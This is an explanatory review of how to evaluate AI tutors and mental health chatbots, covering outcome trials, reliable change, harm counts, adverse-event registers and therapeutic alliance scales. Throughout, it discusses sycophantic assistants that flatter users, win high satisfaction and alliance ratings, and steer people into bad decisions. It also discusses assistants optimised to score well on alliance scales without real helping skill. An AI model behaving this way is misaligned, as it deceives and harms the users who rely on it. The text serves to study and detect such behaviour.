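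Measuring intentions and confidence can help explain why a treatment works. But if they are a trial's main outcomes, the trial can succeed even when the treatment doesn't make anyone's life better.

### Good sessions and good results

Many studies of AI therapists don't follow patients. In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues had six language models and eight trainee psychotherapists write replies to fictional patients. Two experts who did not know the source of each reply rated the models higher on empathy and on validation, meaning how well a reply affirmed the client's experience. In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven professionals compared ten replies by a human therapist with GPT-5.2's replies to the same clients, and rated overall quality at an average of 5.30 for the model and 3.52 for the therapist. In *Distinct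 Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), fifteen experts rated counselling sessions in which AI played both the counsellor and the client, so there was no real client whose improvement could be measured.

Expert ratings of single therapy replies measure how someone conducted a session (process) rather than what happens to the client (outcome). Experts know more about therapy than clients do, but they too may be swayed by a warm and fluent reply, and they can't tell from a single reply whether its affirmation was warranted. A therapist's curt answer may also look poor on its own but make sense as part of an hour's conversation.

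*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured both process and outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 2,383 people to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. Everyone took a practice GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, before the hour and a different one, without help, after it. Scores rose by 6.15 percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the videos. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent within a margin the researchers had defined, though not in the verbal section alone.

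Expert tutors also compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and the researchers checked transcripts for recognised teaching methods. Some models that did poorly on these tests of teaching quality still matched the human tutors on learning gains. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies made up for weaker teaching by letting students practise more. A company choosing a tutor by expert ratings alone might have rejected a model that helped students learn as much as human tutors did.

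Process ratings help explain a result. *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025) measured process and outcome separately. Graders scored how well an AI guide led participants through the treatment, and participants logged how often they had intrusive memories of distressing videos. If the memories had not become less frequent, the grades would have helped show whether the treatment itself had failed or the AI had delivered it badly.

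### Testing people without the assistant

If an assistant is meant to teach, the outcome measured should be what people can later do without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. After a maths lesson, students practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. Then they all took an exam without help. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same.

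The students misjudged how much they had learned. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that those with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done significantly better. Both chatbots would have seemed harmless or helpful if judged by practice scores or students' opinions. Dolan also reports that most students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, which it got right only 51% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but students may learn no more by copying their answers.

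In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57%, and people who had never had it solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed 43 people without AI and only 6 with it, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% and the others 77%.

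They also counted how often people pressed a "skip" button, which measures giving up without relying on self-reports. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so there was little reason to skip except to avoid effort. AI users skipped more in the first experiment (20% versus 11%), but the difference in the second was not statistically significant.

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, with or without AI. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. That result may be slightly inflated, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test. On a surprise test a week later, when no one broke the rules, the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations), though chance could explain that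 difference (p = 0.068).

Here, too, students' own ratings did not reflect the result. Students rated their knowledge about the same on a scale from 0 to 10 whether or not they had used AI.

The essay results show why it matters whether students are tested with or without the assistant. Graders who did not know which students had used AI rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher. The few students who had mainly let AI do the writing scored 1.5 standard deviations higher, but their advantage vanished when they wrote a second essay unaided. Students who had used AI mostly for explanations kept a small lead on the second essay. But students chose how to use AI, so those who used it for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

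Such choices may explain much of the disagreement between trials. In six experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, researchers steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor, and those learners scored higher on later tests in four of the six. Across 14 earlier studies of AI and learning, the average effect was 0.19 standard deviations in favour of AI (interval 0.08 to 0.29). *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a larger effect, 0.33, for an AI tutoring platform compared with ordinary revision for school science exams in England, but almost a third of the students did not take the final test.

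The outcome measured should match what the user came for, or what she will have to do without help. A test taken without the assistant is therefore not always the right measure. Someone who wants a clear letter to her landlord benefits if the letter is good, even if she could not write the next one alone.

### Checking decisions later

A user who asks whether to take a new job can rate the advice at once, but she will know much more in six months. Researchers can then ask whether she is still in the job, what she earns and whether she would choose it again. Asking whether she followed the advice isn't enough, because people can follow advice that does them no good.

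Good decisions sometimes turn out badly, so one person's result means little. Across a few hundred people in each arm, luck should roughly even out.

Researchers can also ask users to predict how their plans will turn out, then score the predictions. Suppose two people plan to open cafés. One discusses her plan with an agreeing assistant and puts the chance that she will still be trading in a year at 90%. The other uses a questioning assistant and says 60%. If both cafés close within the year, the outcome counts as 0 for each. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, squares the difference between the prediction and the outcome, which gives 0.9² = 0.81 for the first and 0.6² = 0.36 for the second, where lower is better. Over many users, an assistant that made people overconfident would produce worse scores, even if they enjoyed its encouragement.

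### Fixing a personal goal in advance

People use a general assistant for such different purposes that no single questionnaire can cover them. Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 to evaluate mental health services, gives each person their own scale. Before the trial, the person and an interviewer describe five possible results and score them from −2 to +2, where 0 is the result they realistically expect. The project manager's scale might look like this.

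| Score | Working with the colleague after one month |
|---|---|
| −2 | They avoid each other |
| −1 | They exchange only necessary emails |
| 0 | They have resumed their weekly meeting |
| +1 | They also share at least one task |
| +2 | They have agreed to run the next project together |

Researchers usually combine scores on several equally important goals by calculating T = 50 + 10 × (sum of scores) / √(0.7n + 0.3n²), where n is the number of goals and 0.3 is the assumed correlation between them. If a user scores +1 on one goal and 0 on another, T = 50 + 10 / √2.6, or about 56. A T of 50 means that, on balance, the user did as well as expected.

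The interviewer should write down the goal and its five levels before the computer assigns anyone to an arm, so that easy goals are about equally common in each. If users set goals after meeting their assistant, a flattering one might talk them into choosing a goal they had nearly achieved already. At the end, an interviewer who doesn't know the user's arm scores the goal against the written levels. The interviewer can check a calendar or ask the colleague whether a weekly meeting has resumed, and the user's mood has little effect on the answer.

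PSYCHLOPS, a one-page form from King's College London, is quicker. A client describes in her own words the two problems that trouble her most and one thing they make hard to do. She rates each from 0 to 5, along with how she has felt in the past week, for a total of up to 20. After treatment she rates the same problems again. The form captures problems that the PHQ-9 leaves out, but mood and gratitude can affect her answers as much as they affect any other self-report. It needs a comparison group, because people tend to name whatever is worst at the moment, and that may ease without treatment.

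Goals can change for good reasons. The project manager may realise that she would be happier in another team, which would count as a failure on a fixed scale. Researchers can record the new goal, but they should still score the original one, because an assistant can also make people feel successful by talking them out of difficult goals.

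## Counting who improved and who got worse

Researchers usually report the average outcome, which can hide harm to some users. Suppose 100 people use an assistant for a month. Depression scores fall by 4 points in 50 of them and rise by 4 points in the other 50. The average change is zero, the same as if the assistant had affected nobody.

A wider spread of scores sometimes suggests that an assistant helped some users and harmed others. If the standard deviation would otherwise have been 5, an assistant that raised or lowered each user's score by 4 points at random would widen it to √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4. But an assistant that helped its most depressed users and harmed its least depressed ones could leave the spread unchanged. Researchers therefore also count how many people in each arm improved and how many got worse, which requires deciding how large a change must be to count.

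### Reliable change and recovery

Measurement error alone can move a person's score by several points. In 1991 the psychologists Neil Jacobson, who later criticised the *Consumer Reports* survey, and Paula Truax published what has become the usual way of allowing for this. Their reliable change index divides the change in a person's score by the standard error of the difference:

index = (score after − score before) / (s × √(2(1 − r)))

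Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the questionnaire's reliability. The share of the variance that comes from error is 1 − r, and the formula doubles it because both scores contain error. If s is 5.5 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and r is 0.85, the standard error of the difference is 5.5 × √0.3, or about 3 points. Error alone takes the index beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time, so the threshold is 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.9 points. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a change must be at least 6 points to count as reliable.

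This does not make a reliable change 95% certain to be real. Among 1,000 people whose depression has not changed at all, about 25 will seem to have reliably improved and another 25 to have reliably deteriorated, so all of the roughly 50 reliable changes will be false. A reliable change may also be too small to matter. As McAleavey (2022) points out in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, the index shows that a true change of exactly zero is unlikely, but not how large the true change was.

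Jacobson and Truax therefore added a second test, which a change passes if it moves the person from the range typical of patients into the range typical of the general population. A change that passes both tests is clinically significant. One common cut-off between the two ranges is the midpoint of the groups' averages. If patients average 16 on the PHQ-9 and the general population averages 4, this cut-off is 10.

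*Validity of clinically significant change classifications yielded by Jacobson-Truax and Hageman-Arrindell methods* describes the four classes the tests produce. The table applies these classes to four invented users.

| User | Before | After | Change | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 17 | 7 | −10 | Recovered: a reliable fall to below 10 |
| Ben | 22 | 14 | −8 | Improved: a reliable fall, but still above 10 |
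| Chloe | 11 | 8 | −3 | Unchanged: now below 10, but the fall is not reliable |
| Dev | 12 | 19 | +7 | Deteriorated: a reliable rise |

Not all studies define these labels the same way. In *A waitlist-controlled trial of group cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and anxiety*, which treated people with Parkinson's disease, "improved" meant passing the cut-off without a reliable change, so Chloe would have counted as improved.

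A person's starting score also limits whether she can count as improved or worse. Someone who starts at 4 can rise by 6 points but cannot fall by 6, while someone who starts at 24 cannot rise by 6 because the scale ends at 27. Most users of a general assistant are not depressed, so a trial that admits all of them may find more reliable deterioration than improvement even if the assistant has no effect.

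### The smallest change that people notice

The minimal important difference is the smallest change that patients notice and care about. To estimate it, researchers often ask patients after treatment whether they feel the same, a little better or much better, and average the change in score among those who answer "a little better". If that average is 3 points, Chloe's fall of 3 may matter to her, though it is too small to distinguish from error in one person. With a very precise questionnaire, a reliable change may be too small for anyone to notice.

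This method relies on people's impressions of how much they have changed, which flattery can influence. Users of a flattering assistant might say they feel a little better when their scores have fallen by only 1 point on average. If the developer used that figure as the minimal important difference, trivial changes would count as improvement. It is safer to take the figure from earlier research on other treatments.

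The threshold for counting someone as worse can change a result considerably. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports how many people's depression scores had worsened after eight weeks. When only increases larger than the minimal important difference counted, 7.9% of app users and 13% of the control group had got worse. When any increase counted, the figures were 27.6% and 44.4%. The app group did better under both thresholds, but the gap was about 5 percentage points under the first and 17 under the second.

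### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

The number needed to treat is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to do well than would have without it. It equals 1 divided by the difference between the two groups' success rates. *Mostly harmless?*, an article on the adverse effects of psychotherapy, gives remission rates for depression of 43% with psychotherapy, 33% with usual care and 23% in passive control groups. The number needed to treat is 10 compared with usual care (1 / 0.10) and 5 compared with a passive control group (1 / 0.20). A company that advertises such a number should also state what the treatment was compared with.

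The number needed to treat also depends on how success is defined. *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* compares 100 people who received the training with 98 on a waiting list. Depression reliably improved in 46 people in the training group and 19 on the waiting list, which gives a number needed to treat of 3.8. When success meant ending the trial below the cut-off for depression, the counts were 47 and 30, and the number needed to treat rose to 6.1.

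Depression reliably worsened in 13 people who had the training and 22 on the waiting list, so about 11 people would need the training to prevent one of them from getting worse. The confidence interval for that number ran from 5 to infinity. Infinity would mean that both groups worsened at the same rate, so the training may not have prevented anyone from getting worse.

The number needed to harm works the same way for bad results. Suppose 30% of an assistant's users reliably improve, compared with 20% of people without it, while 9% of its users get worse, compared with 5% without it. The number needed to treat is 10 and the number needed to harm is 25. Among 100 users, 10 more improve and 4 more get worse than would have without the assistant. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each group gains or loses, and on whether the developer can identify the people at risk beforehand.

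Both are net figures. The 10 extra improvements could mean that the assistant helped 10 people, or that it helped 15 and prevented 5 others from improving on their own. A trial that puts each person in only one arm cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### How often people get worse

A programme intended to help people can harm them. In *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016) describe the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an American programme for delinquent adolescents. An evaluation in the 1950s indicated that the intervention group went on to offend more than the control group.

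In trials of therapy for adult depression, a median of 4% of clients deteriorate, though in some trials more than 10% do. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018), a meta-analysis of 18 trials, found that therapy cut the risk of deterioration by 61% compared with control conditions. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* pools data on 3,805 people. Of those who used online therapy without a therapist's support, 5.8% got significantly worse, compared with 9.1% of people in the control groups.

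Most of the 5.8% may have got worse because of a bereavement or the ordinary course of depression, but without the control groups, the therapy might seem to have harmed them all. The UK trial of personal advice found deterioration in every arm, including the one that talked about hobbies. But a lower rate with treatment does not rule out harm, because, as *Safety of psychological interventions for adult posttraumatic stress disorder* notes, a treatment that works overall may still harm individuals.

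*Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a deterioration rate of 6.7% for mental health apps. The odds of deterioration were 0.79 times those in control groups, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.01. At least in trials that report deterioration, apps may therefore prevent some of it and are unlikely to increase it much.

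Many trials don't report how many participants got worse. Only 6% of trials comparing psychotherapy for adult depression with a control condition reported deterioration rates, and only 55 of the 171 app trials that Linardon and colleagues found reported adverse events, meaning any unwanted medical or psychological events during the trial. Researchers may be more willing to publish these figures when they are reassuring. Reporting shows signs of improving. An early survey, cited in *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, found adequate reporting of harm in 21% of psychiatric drug trials and in none of the trials of other mental health treatments. More recently, *Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* found explicit reports of harm in 60% of 85 trials. However, that review started from trials with published protocols, and such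 trials may be more careful than most.

### How cut-offs can mislead

The reliable change index leaves many people unclassified. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* covers 38 trials, in which 54% of young people in therapy reliably improved and 6% reliably deteriorated. The other 40%, and 55% of the control groups, changed too little to be classified as either, though some of them had really got better or worse.

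McAleavey estimated how many people really got worse by separating real change from error. If changes are expressed in standard errors of the difference, the thresholds for reliable change are −1.96 and 1.96. A bell curve with 54% of its area below the first and 6% above the second has an average of −2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70. Part of that spread is error, which has a standard deviation of 1 in these units. Because variances add, the standard deviation of the real changes is √(2.70² − 1²), or about 2.5. A bell curve with that spread and the same average has 19% of its area above zero, so by this estimate about one in five young people became more depressed during therapy. In the control groups, the same estimate was 36%, compared with the 13% who had reliably deteriorated.

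McAleavey's 19% includes people who got worse by an amount too small to notice, and it assumes that real changes follow a bell curve. The 6%, by contrast, is too low because it leaves out people who got noticeably worse but not by enough to rule out measurement error. Therapy did better than the control conditions by either count.

The threshold also depends on the reliability figure that researchers choose. With s still at 5.5, a reliability of 0.75 raises the threshold from 5.9 points to 7.6, and a reliability of 0.92 lowers it to 4.3. Dev, whose score rose by 7, would count as unchanged if the threshold were 7.6. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility of the Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation* mentions a debate over whether to use Cronbach's alpha or the correlation between repeated tests. The two can differ considerably for the same questionnaire. A developer who chose the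 figure after seeing the results could pick one that counts some users who got worse as unchanged, so researchers should fix it in advance.

Cut-offs also discard information. A fall of 6 points counts the same as a fall of 16, and a fall of 5 isn't counted. Even with the best possible cut-off, researchers who only count the people on each side of it need nearly 100 people in each arm to have the same chance of detecting an effect size of 0.5 as they would by comparing averages with 64. It therefore makes sense to use the average as the main test, report the counts beside it, and publish a chart of each person's change.

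### Asking people about harm

A depression questionnaire will miss many kinds of harm. Rozental and colleagues developed the Negative Effects Questionnaire to find more of them. It lists 32 possible effects of treatment. For each one, people report whether it happened and, if so, how badly it affected them (from "not at all" to "extremely") and whether the treatment or other circumstances probably caused it.

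The effects fall into six groups. Ten are symptoms, such as worse sleep or more anxiety, and eleven concern the quality of the treatment, such as not understanding it. The rest are dependency on the treatment or therapist, fear that other people will find out about the treatment, hopelessness and a sense of failure.

In a Swedish sample of 653 therapy patients, 38% blamed the treatment for bringing back unpleasant memories, 37% blamed it for increased anxiety, and 17% said their original problem had got worse. About 11% thought they had become dependent on the treatment. These rates are probably too high for therapy in general, because 464 of the patients had responded to a newspaper article or radio programme about the negative effects of therapy.

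Researchers can adapt the questionnaire to other settings. *School-based social skills group training (SKOLKONTAKT™)* replaced "therapist" with "group trainer", and a version for AI could ask about dependency on the assistant. But the questions on quality are close to questions about satisfaction, so a flattering assistant may score well on them. The question about causes is also hard to answer, because a user who fell out with her brother because of an assistant's advice may well blame him rather than the assistant. It is better to count every effect in both arms, whatever people think caused it, and compare the totals.

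Some unpleasant effects are part of a treatment that works. Exposure therapy makes people anxious before it makes them calmer, and the project manager found the second assistant's questions tiresome. Rozental and colleagues cite an older argument that the client, the therapist and society may each judge the same result differently. With flattery too, someone who feels better after cutting off a friend may report no harm, even though the friend would report a lot.

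### Adverse events in chatbot trials

In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies. Only two had formally monitored adverse events, and none had defined what counted as one. One was the Therabot trial. The other tested a generative version of Woebot and recorded no serious harm, but four instances of undesirable behaviour by the chatbot, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking. Researchers need to know about faults in what chatbots write, but these faults don't show whether anyone's life got worse.

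A more recent trial, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to a therapy app with a generative chatbot or to a digital workbook with the same content. Limbic, which makes the app, ran the trial. Every week for six weeks, the researchers directly asked participants in both groups whether they had experienced any new adverse physical or mental health events.

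About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one event, and none of the events was serious. A rough calculation suggests the app could have raised the share by as much as 7 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 10. Participants had reported injuries, infections and family conflicts as well as anxiety and depression. A question this broad can easily hide a real harm. If 35% of people would report an event anyway and an assistant harms 2% of its users at random, the share reporting an event rises only to about 36%.

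Of the 190 events in the app group, one report criticised the app, for not relieving stress at work. Users could also label the chatbot's messages as helpful, unhelpful or harmful. They rated 1,222 conversations and called one harmful, and a therapist who reviewed it considered the chatbot's behaviour benign. Such labels are useful for finding offensive or frightening replies but much less useful for finding flattery, because a user who has been talked into a bad decision will probably choose "helpful".

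The app group spent almost four times as long with their material as the workbook group, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the extra use did not make many people worse. It provides little evidence about the most vulnerable users, because the researchers excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm.

Both arms need the same questions on the same schedule, as in this trial, because otherwise the arm with more contact may have more chances to report problems. The protocol for a depression trial, *Evaluating 20-session augmented depression therapy for complex depression (ADepT+) versus usual care*, anticipates more reports of problems from the therapy group for this reason.

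### Harms too rare for a trial

No serious adverse event occurred among the 322 people in the app group, but the true risk may still be well above zero. If each person's risk is p, the chance that none of n people is affected is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n, so 3 / n is the approximate 95% upper limit on the risk, a result known as the rule of three. For 322 people, the limit is 0.93%. The trial's result is therefore compatible with up to about 9,300 people having a serious adverse event if a million similar people used the app for six weeks.

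To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, researchers would need to observe no events in 30,000 people. They would need even more people if the event also happens without the assistant. If one person in 1,000 would normally have a psychiatric emergency during a trial, and an assistant doubled that risk, the trial would need about 23,500 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting trials, acknowledges that trials cannot detect differences in rare harms.

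Some harms also take longer to develop than most trials last. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues that risk often builds gradually over long conversations. It describes the case of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including over 3,000 messages about mental health and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. A trial with a single 20-minute chat cannot detect this kind of problem.

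Companies and health services can monitor far more people for far longer than a trial can. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases, that patients donate their transcripts, and that researchers link these to hospital admissions and other health records. The health records matter because a transcript may look harmless while the user is losing sleep or withdrawing from friends. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register of adverse events, like those for drugs, that families could also report to.

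A register cannot give a rate of harm because it leaves out people who used an assistant without trouble. Reports may also rise after a news story, even if harm does not. Linked records could supply the total number of users, but heavy users may still have more crises because distress leads people to use an assistant more. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will also have a crisis unrelated to the assistant. A register is more useful for finding harms that nobody thought to ask about. If several doctors report patients who stopped taking their medication after an assistant agreed they no longer needed it, researchers can ask about medication in both arms of the next trial.

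## What alliance scales can and cannot show

A patient who stops her medication because an assistant agreed that she no longer needed it may trust that assistant more than before. Therapists also need their clients' trust, which psychotherapy researchers have long measured with questionnaires about the alliance between therapist and client. Developers of mental health chatbots have borrowed these questionnaires, and some report that users bond with the software about as closely as clients bond with therapists. Flattery could also produce a high score, so the score's usefulness depends on what the questions cover and how well the answers predict improvement.

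### Goals, tasks and bond

In the 1970s the psychologist Edward Bordin divided the alliance into three parts. The first is agreement between client and therapist on goals, or what the therapy should change. The second is agreement on tasks, or what they will do to reach those goals, such as keeping a diary of anxious thoughts. The third is a bond of trust, liking and respect. Bordin meant this description to fit any therapy, though he expected the kind of relationship needed to vary from one therapy to another.

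The Working Alliance Inventory scores each part separately. The original has 36 questions, and the short revised version has 12, four for each part, which clients answer on a scale from 1 to 5. One question about goals is whether the client and her therapist agree on what she should work on. One about tasks is whether therapy gives her new ways of looking at her problem. Questions about the bond include whether the therapist respects her, and cares about her even when she does things the therapist disapproves of.

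Researchers who study chatbots often keep these questions and replace the therapist's name with the chatbot's. A six-question digital version includes questions about whether users trust the app to guide them towards their goals and whether it is easy to use, though ease of use has little to do with a relationship. It is still an open question whether people can have an alliance with software at all, as the title of a 2025 review, *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist*, suggests.

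Flattery can raise the goal and task scores as well as the bond score. Suppose the project manager wants to prove that her colleague was careless. An assistant that accepts this goal at once would score high on goal agreement, and if it offers to draft a complaint, it would probably score high on task agreement too. A therapist who spent two sessions questioning the goal would score lower during those sessions. Agreeing with the user probably helps least on the question about new ways of looking at a problem.

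### How well alliance predicts outcome

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients. Clients with a better alliance tended to have better results at the end of therapy, with an average correlation of 0.278 (interval 0.256 to 0.299). Alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation was almost the same (0.275) in 23 samples of people who had therapy over the internet.

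If you pick two clients at random, the one with the better alliance will also have the better outcome about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if alliance and outcome were unrelated. If final depression scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, clients whose alliance is one standard deviation above average will finish, on average, about 1.5 points below the overall mean.

The link between alliance and outcome is consistent, with a negative correlation in only 2% of the samples, but a person's alliance score is a weak predictor of their outcome. The link is also weaker than the one between satisfaction and symptom change in the Norwegian clinics, though those patients rated their satisfaction after treatment, which may have strengthened that link. Timing seems to matter for alliance too, since its correlation with outcome was 0.22 when researchers measured alliance in the first five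 sessions and 0.30 when they measured it near the end.

Alliance scales may also partly measure satisfaction. *Responsible Relations*, a review of therapy delivered by text, found two studies that tested whether alliance predicted clients' satisfaction, and it was a strong predictor in both. Alliance was less consistently linked to clinical results, with significant correlations for 8 of 13 treatments.

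Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 different alliance measures, and even the best-established ones share less than half of their variance. A company that reports "high alliance" should therefore state which questions it asked.

### Does a good alliance cause improvement?

Alliance could predict outcome without contributing to it. A client who already feels better by the third session has good reason to like her therapist and believe in the tasks of therapy, and she will probably also finish in better health than most.

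Researchers can test whether alliance predicts improvement by adjusting for any improvement that came before the alliance rating. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes a study of an internet programme in which alliance after three weeks was still linked to improvement after this adjustment. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence With Depressive Symptom* followed 98 depressed outpatients and found no significant link between the quality of the relationship five weeks into therapy and either earlier or later improvement. But that study was small and may have missed a link of ordinary size, since the correlation with earlier improvement was 0.14, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.43.

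The correlation between alliance and outcome doesn't seem to come mainly from any tendency of some clients to rate everything favourably, including their therapist and their own progress. It was 0.25 when clients reported the outcome themselves, 0.22 when independent observers judged it, and 0.23 when it was measured in other ways, such as days of sobriety or readmission to hospital.

Researchers can deal with rating habits more directly by following the same client from session to session. Suppose a client usually rates her alliance at 4 but rates it 4.5 after the third session. They can then check whether her symptoms are milder than usual at the start of the fourth. Because they compare her only with herself, it doesn't matter whether she is a generous rater.

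Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, tracked alliance and symptoms over the first seven sessions, using data on 5,350 people from 17 studies. Clients typically rated their symptoms before each session and their alliance after it. A better alliance than usual tended to precede milder symptoms at the next session, and milder symptoms tended to precede a better alliance. Improvement in either may therefore encourage improvement in the other.

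This is better evidence of cause than a single correlation, but it still doesn't account for influences that change from week to week. If a client's employer settles a dispute with her on Monday, she may enjoy Tuesday's session more and feel less depressed a week later. A useful exercise could also improve both the alliance rating and the symptoms.

*Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which outcomes depended more on a therapist's average alliance than on differences in alliance among that therapist's patients. Averaging evens out individual patients' habits, so this finding suggests that something about the therapist matters. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, describe the research on this question as somewhat mixed, but *Psychotherapy Works* reports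 that, according to meta-analysis, therapists who build better alliances get somewhat better results.

Everyone who uses the same version of an assistant has, in effect, the same therapist, so correlations among those users cannot show whether a different version would help them more. Assistants with better alliances also may not be more helpful, even though therapists with better alliances are. A therapist may earn a strong alliance partly through skills that also help clients, such as noticing when an exercise isn't working. An assistant trained to score well on an alliance scale might do so without those skills.

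### Disagreement and repair

Alliances sometimes break down. A client may think an exercise is pointless, or feel that her therapist has judged her. Psychotherapists call this a rupture. The psychologists Jeremy Safran and Christopher Muran distinguish clients who complain openly from those who withdraw, for example by agreeing politely and saying less. In a repair, the therapist notices the problem, takes it seriously and works through it with the client.

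Flückiger and colleagues (2018) give an example from the fifth session of therapy for anxiety. The client had agreed to keep a diary of his thoughts but now called it silly. The therapist asked whether he meant the diary itself or the thoughts and feelings recorded in it, and he said a bit of both. He then said that he had been wilder before his marriage, that he might have lost something good, and that he was afraid to look at that side of himself honestly.

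A sycophantic assistant might have agreed that the diary was silly and suggested something easier. The client would probably have rated that session well, but he might never have mentioned what he was afraid of. So a helper who never disagrees can score highly on the bond while leaving out the work that helps. The alliance score cannot show this because it comes from the client, who doesn't know what he missed.

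Average scores also hide repairs. If a client rates three sessions at 4.2, 3.1 and 4.3, her average is about 3.9. A client whose assistant always agrees might give 4.5 every time. The first client may have been through a useful disagreement, but her average is lower.

A temporary fall in the score may only mean that the helper was rude or mistaken, so it isn't proof of good work. The score can also recover without a repair. If the second assistant had stopped asking the project manager about her colleague as soon as she became annoyed, her rating would probably have recovered too. Researchers need to read the conversation to see whether the assistant acknowledged her annoyance and returned to the question, or just gave in.

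### Alliance with chatbots

Woebot's developers carried out the best-known early survey. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, analysed answers to the short alliance inventory from about 36,000 adults who had chosen to use the app between November 2019 and August 2020. They compared the bond scores with published figures for other forms of cognitive behavioural therapy, including therapy in person, and concluded that the scores were evidence of human-level bonds with the app.

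This comparison between app users and clinic patients is weak because the groups differed in much more than their helper. People who installed an app out of curiosity and disliked it could delete it before answering, while patients in a clinic may have waited months for a therapist and may have more serious problems. People may also expect less of a chatbot, so a score of 4 could mean that it was friendlier than they expected a machine to be.

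Users can also give high scores before they have done much work with a chatbot. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 users of another chatbot within five days of installation. The average bond score was already 3.98 out of 5, and the average for the whole inventory was 3.64. The overall score rose over the next three days, but only 226 people answered the second time, and they may have been the ones who liked the app most.

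The bond also seems to be the strongest part of these alliances. According to *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, chatbot users average 3.80 on the bond and 3.36 overall. The overall score weights bond, goals and tasks equally, so goals and tasks together average about 3.1. The same calculation gives about 3.5 for Wysa. The overall score doesn't show that these users rated the chatbot higher on caring about them than on helping them work on the right things in the right way.

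Therabot's users gave it an average of 3.59, which the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes as comparable to outpatient therapy. The trial was randomized, but people on the waiting list had no helper to rate, so Therabot's alliance score, like Woebot's, was compared with scores from outside the study. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27. A user one standard deviation below the average would have given Therabot only about 2.3, so "comparable" does not describe everyone's experience.

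A trial in which every arm has a helper allows a fairer comparison. *Anna vs. Judith* (2026) reports a trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety, one psychodynamic and one cognitive behavioural. Average alliance scores rose from 22.3 after the first week to 25.1 by the fourth in the psychodynamic arm, and from 21.7 to 24.2 in the cognitive behavioural arm. The scores were similar even though the therapies were quite different, perhaps because people were responding to features both therapies shared, such as a patient helper who was always available.

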